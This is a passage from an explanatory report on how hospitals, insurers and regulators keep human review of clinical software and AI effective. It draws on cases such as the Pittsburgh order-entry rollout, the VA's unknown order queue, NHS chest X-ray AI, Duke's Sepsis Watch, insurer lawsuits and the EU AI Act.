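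The hospital should also look at each kind of error separately. Clinicians in the children's emergency trial caught 24 of 44 errors overall (55%), but they did badly on abbreviations. With only a few errors of each kind, a test can detect only large failures. Even if doctors catch all 12 planted dose errors, the confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 76% to 100%.

Wrong rejections need the same treatment. If doctors reject ten of the 240 sound drafts, the rate is 4.2%, just within the hospital's 5% limit. The interval runs from 2.3% to 7.5%, so the hospital can't be sure the doctors will stay within the limit.

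### What a test before purchase cannot show

A seeded-error test measures how people review during one hour, when they know that somebody is checking. It can't show how they will review after six months in which nearly every draft has been fine, when their attention may have drifted. Nobody can shorten those months in a laboratory, so the hospital will need to repeat the test in live use.

The test also does not measure how often the tool makes mistakes, because the hospital chose how many errors to plant. Measuring that requires a separate check of unaltered drafts. The test covers only the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. If a software update starts mixing up two patients with the same surname, reviewers who scored well at catching wrong doses may still miss the mix-up.

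An error that reviewers miss in the test wouldn't always harm a patient. A pharmacist might query the dose, or the patient might know the tablet is the wrong one. A test of summaries alone leaves out these later checks, so it can make the whole system look more dangerous than it is.

Most of the other differences make reviewers look better in a test than they will be in routine work, because they are fresher and more watchful when tested. A hospital whose doctors catch 42% of errors in a test has little reason to expect 90% on the ward. If it changes the design and tests again, it should plant new errors, because doctors who remember the old ones will seem to have improved.

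## Installing the system with the review step intact

A hospital can choose an accurate tool and test its reviewers, yet still lose the review step during installation. Technicians connect the software to the hospital's other systems, and somebody decides when its output appears and who can open it. These decisions vary from site to site, so a product that is safe at one hospital may be harmful at another. The best-known evidence comes from computerised ordering, in which doctors enter prescriptions and tests in the electronic health record instead of writing them on paper.

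### Three children's hospitals and one company's software

In October 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to computerised ordering over six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) studied children who arrived there from other hospitals. It found that 39 of 1,394 died before the switch and 36 of 548 died after it.

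Two other children's hospitals installed ordering software from the same company, Cerner, and had better results. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) studied intensive care at the one in Seattle, and Longhurst, Parast and colleagues (2010) studied the Stanford hospital in *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*.

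| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | All inpatients except obstetric ones |
| Period before | 13 months | 13 months | Nearly seven years |
| Period after | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Death rate before | 2.8% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Death rate after | 6.6% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

The Seattle change was not statistically significant, but it gave no sign of the harm in Pittsburgh.

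Han and colleagues describe several ways in which the Pittsburgh rollout slowed urgent care. Staff had previously ordered drugs while a child was still on the way, but the new software did not accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Entering an order took a minute or two, far longer than writing one. The hospital had also moved its intensive care drugs to a central pharmacy and, unlike the Seattle hospital, had not prepared sets of standard intensive care orders.

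The studies can't establish that the same software killed children in one city and saved them in another. All three compare a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Chance is an unlikely explanation in Pittsburgh, because at the old rate about 15 of the 548 children would have died, far fewer than did. But the five months after the switch fell mostly in winter, when children's respiratory infections are more common, while the 13 months before it covered every season. The odds of death were still about three times as high after adjustment for how ill the children were, but adjustment only removes differences that somebody measured.

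The Stanford study has a much longer baseline, so seasonal variation is less of a problem. After adjustment, deaths fell by 20%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could have been tiny. The hospital had also introduced a rapid response team for deteriorating patients in 2005. A separate study linked that team to an 18% fall in mortality, so some of the improvement may have been due to the team rather than the computer system.

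Even so, the delays in Pittsburgh are a plausible cause of harm, and most of them came from local decisions about the rollout. A buyer should therefore attribute another hospital's good result to both the product and the way that hospital installed it. The buyer can ask existing customers which settings they changed and what went wrong in the first month.

A group of hospitals could get better evidence by randomizing the order in which its sites go live. It could then compare sites using the software with sites still waiting for it during the same season.

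### New errors in a working system

Software can also introduce errors while working as its makers intended. For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues interviewed and surveyed staff at a Pennsylvania teaching hospital and identified 22 ways its ordering system made medication errors more likely. Doctors sometimes had to open as many as 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs. Some thought the doses listed on screen were recommendations, but the list only showed which tablet sizes the pharmacy stocked.

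The study relied largely on what staff reported and did not count errors, and the system was already old. The 20-screen example still matters for AI review. A hospital may have promised that doctors will compare each draft with the medication chart, but if the installed software spreads the chart over several screens, many doctors will probably stop checking it.

Hospitals can test their ordering systems after installation. In a test run by the Leapfrog Group, a US patient safety organisation, staff enter orders for invented patients into their own hospital's system, including some that would endanger a real patient, and record whether the software warns them. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 US hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%, so the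 typical system in 2018 still missed about a third of the dangerous orders.

Scores varied considerably even among hospitals with the same vendor's product, because each hospital decides which warnings to switch on. A later study of more than 100 hospitals by Classen, Longhurst and colleagues (2023) found that those whose clinicians rated their record system more highly tended to score better. This is only a correlation, but it gives hospitals little reason to think they must choose between safe software and software that staff like.

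The Leapfrog test measures whether a warning appears but not whether a doctor heeds it, so a hospital could raise its score by switching on every possible alert and exhausting its staff. A buyer therefore needs both this kind of test and a seeded-error test.

### The orders that nobody received

In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) started using a new Cerner electronic health record at its medical center in Spokane, Washington. By June 2021, the software had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for tests, appointments and other care. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's watchdog, explains how this happened.

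When doctors ordered care, they chose a destination from a drop-down menu. The menu included some destinations that the software didn't recognise for that kind of order. The doctor could still sign the order, and it looked as though it had gone through. The software then sent it to an "unknown queue", which the staff didn't know existed and couldn't open themselves. The department's old record system would not have let the doctor sign such an order.

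Four days after go-live, someone reported missing orders, which led to the discovery of the queue. Clinical reviewers later identified 149 cases of harm and classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but nobody scheduled it. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was hospitalized.

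The department's deputy secretary objected that about 77% of the orders were for radiology and had not actually gone unfulfilled. He or she also said human error was the main reason orders went unfulfilled. The first objection may mean the figure of 11,000 overstates how much care patients missed. The second is weak, because the software offered the faulty destinations and accepted the orders. The VA Office of Inspector General also found no evidence that Cerner had given the department usable information about the queue before the system went live.

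Repairs were slow. Cerner removed the mismatched destinations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. In June 2022, an official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had checked it that morning and found 522.

No AI was involved, but the invented hospital could easily build a queue like this, because its doctors can hold back a faulty discharge summary. If nobody is responsible for the summaries they hold back, a doctor could catch a wrong dose and the patient's family doctor would receive no summary.

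The VA is now rolling out its new health record system faster. It had used the system at only six sites by March 2024, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, November 2026 testimony from the US Congress's audit office. After a three-year pause for improvements, the department added 13 sites in six months of 2026 and plans 26 more in 2027. Officials told the auditors that four Michigan sites were generally meeting their performance targets, though a survey of users was unfinished. The department had not fully implemented 11 of the auditors' 18 past recommendations.

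An association of VA doctors and dentists wants the department to pause the new health record system and fix the existing sites first. It has also called for independent patient safety reviews (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). The performance targets don't settle this disagreement, since a site can serve most patients as well as before and still lose some orders.

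### Installing AI at 66 NHS trusts

England's AI Diagnostic Fund gave £21 million to 12 regional networks in 2023 to install AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. The networks covered 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Ramsay and colleagues studied ten of the networks, drawing on 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. They found that the purchase and early preparation took far longer than planned.

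| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | By November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using the AI | | 24 of 66 by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025 |

Each network received between four and nine bids. Some panel members said it was hard to make an informed choice because sellers had sent so many documents, some of them excessively technical. Ramsay and colleagues point out that panels could easily have missed key details. Some networks responded by asking members to score only the parts they had expertise in. That is sensible, but someone still has to read the clinical plan and the description of the computer systems together, because a review step depends on both.

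Panel members also said the bids contained little about local conditions. For example, sellers' diagrams of how the AI would connect to a trust's systems did not match the systems the network had described. Trusts stored and managed their images with different software, so technicians often had to repeat the connection work at each trust. One network avoided this because it had already standardised its systems. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a shared system, which may help with future AI but delayed this installation.

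Safety approvals also differed between trusts. Many would not or could not accept forms that didn't follow their own template, and some approval meetings were infrequent. Dedicated project managers helped. Where there weren't any, clinicians and other staff did the work on top of their normal jobs.

### The rule that people read the scan first

The programme required staff to assess each scan before looking at the AI's result, and their interpretation took precedence over the AI's.

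Eight networks planned to train "super users", clinicians who would learn to use the tool and then teach their colleagues. In the sessions the researchers watched, the seller's staff demonstrated the AI on the local system. They showed how it highlighted areas of a scan and displayed its confidence, and they stressed the order of the steps. Most of the clinicians who read scans would then have learned that order from a busy colleague.

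One trust's system couldn't limit access to trained staff, so the trust decided to keep a log of who had completed the training. Staff recognised that a log would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and the staff change more often. Some senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if both the AI and the reader missed a condition, but the training did not cover this.

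Many of the tools also moved urgent scans up the queue, which may have undermined the rule. One network labelled scans "critical", "high" or "standard". A radiologist who opens a scan marked "critical" already knows roughly what the AI found, even if its detailed reading is still hidden. A hospital that wants an independent first look would have to hide the label as well, perhaps by having the software choose the next scan without showing the reason.

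Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often staff followed the rule. The first phase of the evaluation ended before the researchers could study daily use. For the second phase, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) lists fidelity among its research questions. The researchers planned to study it through interviews, documents and observed meetings, which might show that people look at the AI first but not how often. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the researchers about their results, doesn't mention compliance.

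It shouldn't be hard for a hospital to measure how often staff break the rule that readers save their own opinion before seeing the AI's result. For each scan, the software needs to record when the reader saved an opinion and when the AI's result first appeared on that reader's screen. If the AI's result came first for 300 of 1,000 scans, staff broke the rule at least 30% of the time. The hospital could also configure the software to withhold the result until the reader has saved an opinion. It would then need to check only that readers weren't saving empty reports to see the AI's result.

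### What the second phase found

In the second phase, reported in March 2026, trusts were using the AI in very different ways. Only radiology staff used it at some sites, while a wider range of clinicians did at others. One trust sent much of its scan reading to an outside company. After trusts introduced the AI, the number of patients called for follow-up rose at some and fell at others, and the researchers couldn't say why. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

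Staff generally liked the AI and described it as a second pair of eyes. Where the researchers could measure this, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images highly suspicious for cancer. They calculated that it lowered costs overall, with negligible gains in patients' health, but their data on installation costs were incomplete.

Many trusts couldn't monitor these effects for themselves. The programme had made baseline data a condition of releasing its money, yet Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) had data from only eight of 11 networks to assess in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. Some measures required staff to link records from separate systems by hand. According to Nuffield Trust, a site's ability to collect such data does not seem to have affected whether it got funding. A buyer can avoid this problem by producing its baseline figures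 before it signs. If it can't produce them then, it is unlikely to manage while it is also installing the AI.

Even good monitoring data wouldn't prove that AI caused an improvement. The NHS England official in charge of the programme says in Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* that reports on abnormal scans now take about four days, down from about eight, which is another before-and-after comparison.

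A randomised trial at five trusts was less encouraging. According to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* (2026), moving suspicious X-rays up the queue cut the median reporting time from 47 hours to 34. But patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, not a significant difference. The steps after the X-rays were reported had not changed.

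In 53 cases of cancer, the AI flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report mentioned no abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. The trial tested only the order in which people read the scans, so a radiologist who missed an abnormality hadn't necessarily considered the AI's finding and rejected it. The trial's lead radiologist at Birmingham describes these cases as human readers overruling the AI, which may be true of some of them.

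Woznitza, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise X-rays requested by family doctors. Three months later, the government pledged £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029 (Digital Health, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*, 2026).

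### Mapping the work and running a silent trial

Before installing anything, the buyer should find out how staff do the job now. At the invented hospital, someone could follow ten discharge summaries from the ward to the family doctor, including a few written at night or over a weekend. They might find that a junior doctor who never met the patient writes the summary from the notes two days later, although the official procedure has the treating doctor write it on the day the patient leaves. If so, the hospital's requirement that the reviewer has treated the patient will fail on the first day.

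The next step is a silent trial, in which the system runs on live local data but the staff treating patients don't see its output. Some NHS trusts did this, calling it "shadow mode", after testing the AI on old scans.

A silent trial can reveal serious faults. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Clinicians did not see the model's predictions during the silent trial. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

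The invented hospital could run its tool in the background for four weeks while doctors write summaries as usual. The tool would produce about 5,600 drafts, or 200 a day, and clinicians could check 300 chosen at random against the records. If they found important errors in 15, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 8%, or between 6 and 16 faulty drafts a day. The hospital has assumed 10 until now. If the true figure is 16, reviewers who catch 90% of them would miss about 1.6 a day, more than the one a day the hospital can accept.

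A silent trial can't show whether people catch errors, because no reviewer sees the output. The hospital should repeat its seeded-error test on the installed system if the screens differ from those in the earlier test.

### Settings that can weaken the review

Someone should write down every local setting that affects the review, who chose it and who can change it. These are some that the invented hospital would need to record:

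| Setting | How it could weaken the review |
|---|---|
| When the draft appears | The doctor reads it before forming an independent view |
| What appears beside it | The medication chart is on another screen, so doctors stop checking it |
| Who can open and sign it | Someone without training, or who never met the patient, approves it |
| When the software sends it | A timer releases the summary before anyone has read it |
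| What happens to a rejected draft | It goes to a list that nobody watches |

For tools that flag problems, the list should also include the threshold for a flag. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports interviews with NHS staff about a tool for prioritising chest X-rays. Many of those who read the scans considered the tool too sensitive, and some often disagreed with its labels. A hospital can raise the threshold, but the tool will then miss more real cases.

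The clinicians who agreed on the oversight design should approve the list of settings, because a technician may not realise that a display option affects safety. The hospital also needs to know which settings a software update can reset.

### Testing the path and looking for workarounds

A correct review doesn't help a patient until someone acts on it, so the buyer should test every step between the review and the action. The invented hospital can create fictional patients and have doctors on each ward accept one draft, correct another, discard a third and hold back a fourth. With 12 wards, that makes 48 test drafts. Somebody has to check what each recipient received, because a corrected summary might reach the hospital's own record while the family doctor receives the original.

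The team should also break something on purpose, for example by disconnecting the medication chart, to see whether the doctor gets a warning or just a blank space. Each list where work can wait needs a named person to watch it and a limit on how long anything stays there. At Spokane, staff would probably have found the mismatched destinations if they had sent a test order of each kind to every destination on the menu.

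In the first weeks after the system goes live, someone should watch the reviewers at work and look for workarounds, which logs can miss. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied hospitals where nurses had to scan barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving it. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes away from the bedside and scanned those instead, so the software recorded a check that hadn't happened. The researchers identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, including flat batteries and wristbands that wouldn't scan.

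Most of those causes need a repair. Disciplining the nurses, for example, wouldn't have charged the batteries. At the invented hospital, an observer might find doctors signing the whole day's drafts at six o'clock because the record system takes a minute to open each chart. Reminding them to review each draft carefully won't help much until the charts open faster.

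## Giving reviewers time and authority to disagree

A doctor may approve a faulty draft even when the charts open quickly, because the rota leaves no time to check it or because rejecting it would cause trouble with a manager. Better software won't fix either problem. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had to deal with both when it installed an AI system for sepsis, and its nurses did much of the work.

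### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch estimates every emergency patient's risk of sepsis once an hour. Every five minutes, it also checks whether anyone already meets the criteria for sepsis. An earlier alert system at Duke had worn staff out without helping patients, according to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. The team therefore sent the new alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses instead of its emergency doctors. The work went like this:

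1. A nurse looked through the flagged patients on a tablet.
2. The nurse phoned an emergency doctor about every patient who had sepsis or was at high risk of it.
3. The doctor reviewed the patient independently. Nobody went on the treatment list until the doctor confirmed the diagnosis.
4. The nurse tracked whether the patient got the right tests and drugs within three and six hours, and called the bedside nurse if something was missing.

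The team also limited the workload. Before the November 2018 launch, it agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour and took this into account when setting the threshold. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk. If each patient took ten minutes, a nurse would need three and a half hours a day, on top of other duties around the hospital.

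Rapid response nurses and emergency doctors had rarely worked together before. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between them and other staff. Sendak and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person.

In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins describe a part of the nurses' work that is harder to count, which was persuading more senior colleagues to look at a patient because of a score that neither of them could explain. In WIRED's *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro recalls doctors asking why the AI had flagged a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. According to Data &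 Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses learned how to present the scores to doctors and drew on what they knew about the team's schedules.

Sendak and colleagues include the phone call as a step in the workflow but say little about the tact it required. Elish and Watkins argue that people in AI value inventing a system more than the daily work of making it function, which makes that work invisible. It is also hard to record, because a log can show that a nurse called but not how the nurse won the doctor over. A hospital that bought the same software would not get Duke's nurses, and might not realise that it needed people to do this work.

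The 2020 paper gives no results for patients, so it can't show that the arrangement saved lives. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a 2024 study of a different system, is more encouraging. Nurses decided which alerts to send to doctors, and sent about 55% of them. Deaths fell, and the researchers think the nurses' role helped, though this was another before-and-after comparison.

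### Insurers accused of nominal review

Two US health insurers told their members that doctors or clinical staff would decide claims. Both now face lawsuits alleging that software made the decisions, and neither court has ruled on whether that is true.

Cigna's system, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor for sign-off. The plaintiffs, drawing on a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. All the reviews would take about 100 hours at that speed, but 20,000 hours at four minutes each, which is two months of full-time work for about 60 doctors.

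Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarises its case, the company argues that PxDx was designed to speed up approvals. It says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approved a denial. A doctor may not need long if the codes are enough to decide a claim, but one who looks only at the codes is mostly repeating the software's check, and is unlikely to discover that a code is wrong or that the patient is an exception.

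In March 2025, a judge dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly withheld benefits but let other claims continue (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025)). Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue those other claims because Cigna gave evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills, and they offered no evidence that it had. According to Courthouse News, the judge objected to a reading of the insurance plan under which a medical director merely "pushes the button". Courts generally assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true when deciding a motion to dismiss, so the judge ruled on what the plan promised, not on what Cigna's doctors did. As of August 2026, the trial was set for November 30, 2027 (the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026)).

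The other case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used it to cut off care in nursing facilities. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) explains that the lawsuit's widely repeated 90% error rate for nH Predict is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients allegedly appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody tested the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be far lower than 90%.

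According to Potter, an industry critic, internal documents set a goal for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to the average stay, an employee who gave one patient extra days would have had to shorten other patients' stays. If Potter's account is right, staff had a personal reason to agree with the software, whatever the company's policy on clinical judgement.

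In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the pay and performance reviews of staff who recommend care after a hospital stay, including medical directors (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026)). The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. In September 2026, the two sides were still preparing evidence.

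### Polish officials who rarely changed a profile

Reviewers can face similar pressure in a public office that doesn't need to make a profit. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on an interview. The profile determined what help a person could get. Officials could change the profile, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to Niklas (2019) in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*.

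Niklas reports that officials lacked time and feared repercussions from their supervisors, so they probably let some wrong profiles stand, although a low override rate alone doesn't prove poor checking. Poland's constitutional court found in 2018 that the scheme lacked a proper legal basis, and the government abolished it the following year.

### Paying companies when Medicare doesn't pay

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, pays for most treatment without requiring approval first. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has required approval in six states for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private companies review the requests and can use AI.

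CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the main rules:

- A licensed clinician must review every denial.
- The company can earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it denies a request.
- It loses that payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal.
- CMS audits decisions and reduces payments to companies that are slow or inaccurate.

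According to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, the American Hospital Association objected that companies would receive 10% to 20% of the savings, which it called a "perverse incentive" to deny appropriate care. The clinicians who are supposed to stop wrong denials work on behalf of these companies, which earn less when a denial is stopped.

CMS replies that its rules discourage wrong denials. A company gets only one payment per patient for each service, and has to cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission. But a wrong denial costs the company nothing extra if the patient gives up. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also points out that a doctor can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim, so appealing means risking not being paid.

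Suppose Medicare would have paid $2,000 for a procedure and the company's share is 15%. A denial that stands earns it $300. If one wrong denial in ten is reversed, the company keeps an average of $270 per wrong denial, before its own costs. To make wrong denials unprofitable, CMS would have to take back the $300 and add a penalty of more than $2,700 for each reversal, or find many more wrong denials through audits. One in ten is a guess, but it is close to Potter's figures for private Medicare plans in 2023. About 12% of denials led to an appeal and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so about one denial in ten was reversed.

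The early results are poor, though most concern delays. CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026, according to Newsweek (Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care*). In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. In Washington State, CMS questioned incomplete letters and "denial patterns". The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review.

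Sixteen Washington hospitals reported in April that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records, also found reports of harm to patients (Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). The lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials, according to Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*.

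None of these figures shows the clinicians' catch rate for wrong denials, and CMS doesn't mention measuring it in its description of the safeguards.

WISeR's future is uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The spending law that currently leaves WISeR running expires on December 11, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

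### Blocking the order

Reviewers under pressure may skip a check, so buyers often want the software to force one. The strongest version is a hard stop, which prevents the user from continuing.

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a new, nearly hard-stop alert or to standard practice. The alert was for patients about to receive both the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect.

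| | Nearly hard stop | Standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |

The alert clearly changed prescribing, but the researchers ended the trial early because it had delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately. If the 14% rate had applied to the 194 alerts, prescribers would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. So the block stopped about 85 extra orders, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. Some of those 85 patients may have avoided a serious bleed, but the trial measured prescribing, not bleeding, so it can't show whether the benefits outweighed the delays.

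A hard stop takes authority away from the doctor, who may have information the software lacks. Hard stops are safer when they block actions that can wait. The hypothetical hospital could prevent the software from sending any discharge summary until a doctor has signed it, since a few hours' delay will rarely hurt anyone. It would still need a quick way to bypass the block when a patient's next carer needs the summary at once.

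### Asking for a response, a reason or a signature

A milder remedy is to make clinicians respond to an alert before continuing. Strom and colleagues tested this in a separate trial, also published in 2010, with alerts about combining warfarin and certain painkillers. Requiring a response did not make clinicians more likely to drop the order. They dropped it after 25% of these alerts, compared with 28% for clinicians who saw an ordinary alert.

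Written reasons can have more effect if colleagues will see them. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Some doctors had to justify antibiotic prescriptions in free text that appeared in the patient's record, and their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5%. The control group's rate also fell, from 24% to 13%, so the requirement accounted for about seven percentage points of the drop. A menu of reasons is much weaker. The Alabama doctors who picked meaningless ones to dismiss allergy alerts are an example.

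A hospital that asks for reasons only when doctors overrule the AI makes disagreement more work than agreement. That may discourage correct overrides as well as careless ones. The hospital could instead ask doctors to write a sentence about every draft they reject and about an equal number of accepted drafts, chosen at random. For an accepted draft, the doctor might write which dose they checked and where. Somebody has to read these sentences, because otherwise doctors will soon start writing only "checked".

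Mandatory sign-off, which Ontario's scribes lacked, records who was responsible for the review and helps a hospital find drafts that nobody opened. But Cigna's doctors also signed off on denials, and the lawsuit alleges they did little before signing. If a hospital requires a signature without giving doctors more time to review, it mainly makes them easier to blame. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

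### Why agreeing can be the safer choice

If people blame reviewers more for overruling an AI that is right than for following one that is wrong, reviewers have a reason to agree even when they have doubts.

Suppose a doctor thinks the probability that the AI is wrong is *p*. Let *A* be the cost to the doctor of overruling a correct AI, and *B* the cost of following a wrong one. A doctor who wanted only to avoid blame would overrule the AI when:

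*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

| Cost of overruling a correct AI | How sure the doctor must be that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|
| The same as following a wrong one | More than 50% |
| Three times as high | More than 75% |
| Nine times as high | More than 90% |

In the second row, a doctor who is 70% sure that a dose is wrong would sign the draft anyway. Real doctors also care about their patients, so they won't follow this rule exactly, but blame can still influence them.

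Some evidence suggests that reviewers are more likely to be held liable for a mistake if they disagreed with the AI than if they agreed with it. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked members of the public to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Although the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, 50% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed. Participants weren't real jurors and heard no lawyers argue, so the size of the gap in court could be quite different.

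The law can also have the opposite effect. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argue in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that US doctors are generally safest when they provide standard care. A doctor who harms a patient by following an AI's advice to give an unusual dose may therefore be at greater legal risk than one who ignored the advice. Fear of being sued could make doctors reject good advice when it is unusual and accept bad advice when it looks routine.

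A hospital controls how its managers treat reviewers, even though it can't change how juries think and its contract with the seller can settle only part of the liability. It can schedule the 800 minutes of daily review in the rota, and ban targets for agreeing with the AI or for drafts signed per hour. It can promise not to discipline a doctor who holds back a draft in good faith, even if the draft turns out to be right. A junior doctor who doubts a consultant's diagnosis also needs someone to call, including at night.

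The seeded-error test can help show whether these measures are enough. After scoring it, the hospital can use an anonymous survey to ask the doctors whether they left in any errors they had noticed, and why. A doctor who missed a wrong dose may need more time or a better screen, but if the doctor noticed it and signed anyway, the problem is probably with management.

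## Writing oversight into the contract

A hospital can schedule review time on its own, but only the seller can make the software log what reviewers do or warn the hospital before an update changes the drafts. The law already requires some of this, though probably less than many buyers assume, and several of the rules changed in 2026.

### Duties in Europe and England

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for "high-risk" systems between the provider, usually the seller, and the deployer, the organisation using the system. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, reversing its output and stopping it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep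 any logs it controls for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a minimum time for review.

These duties haven't started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products.

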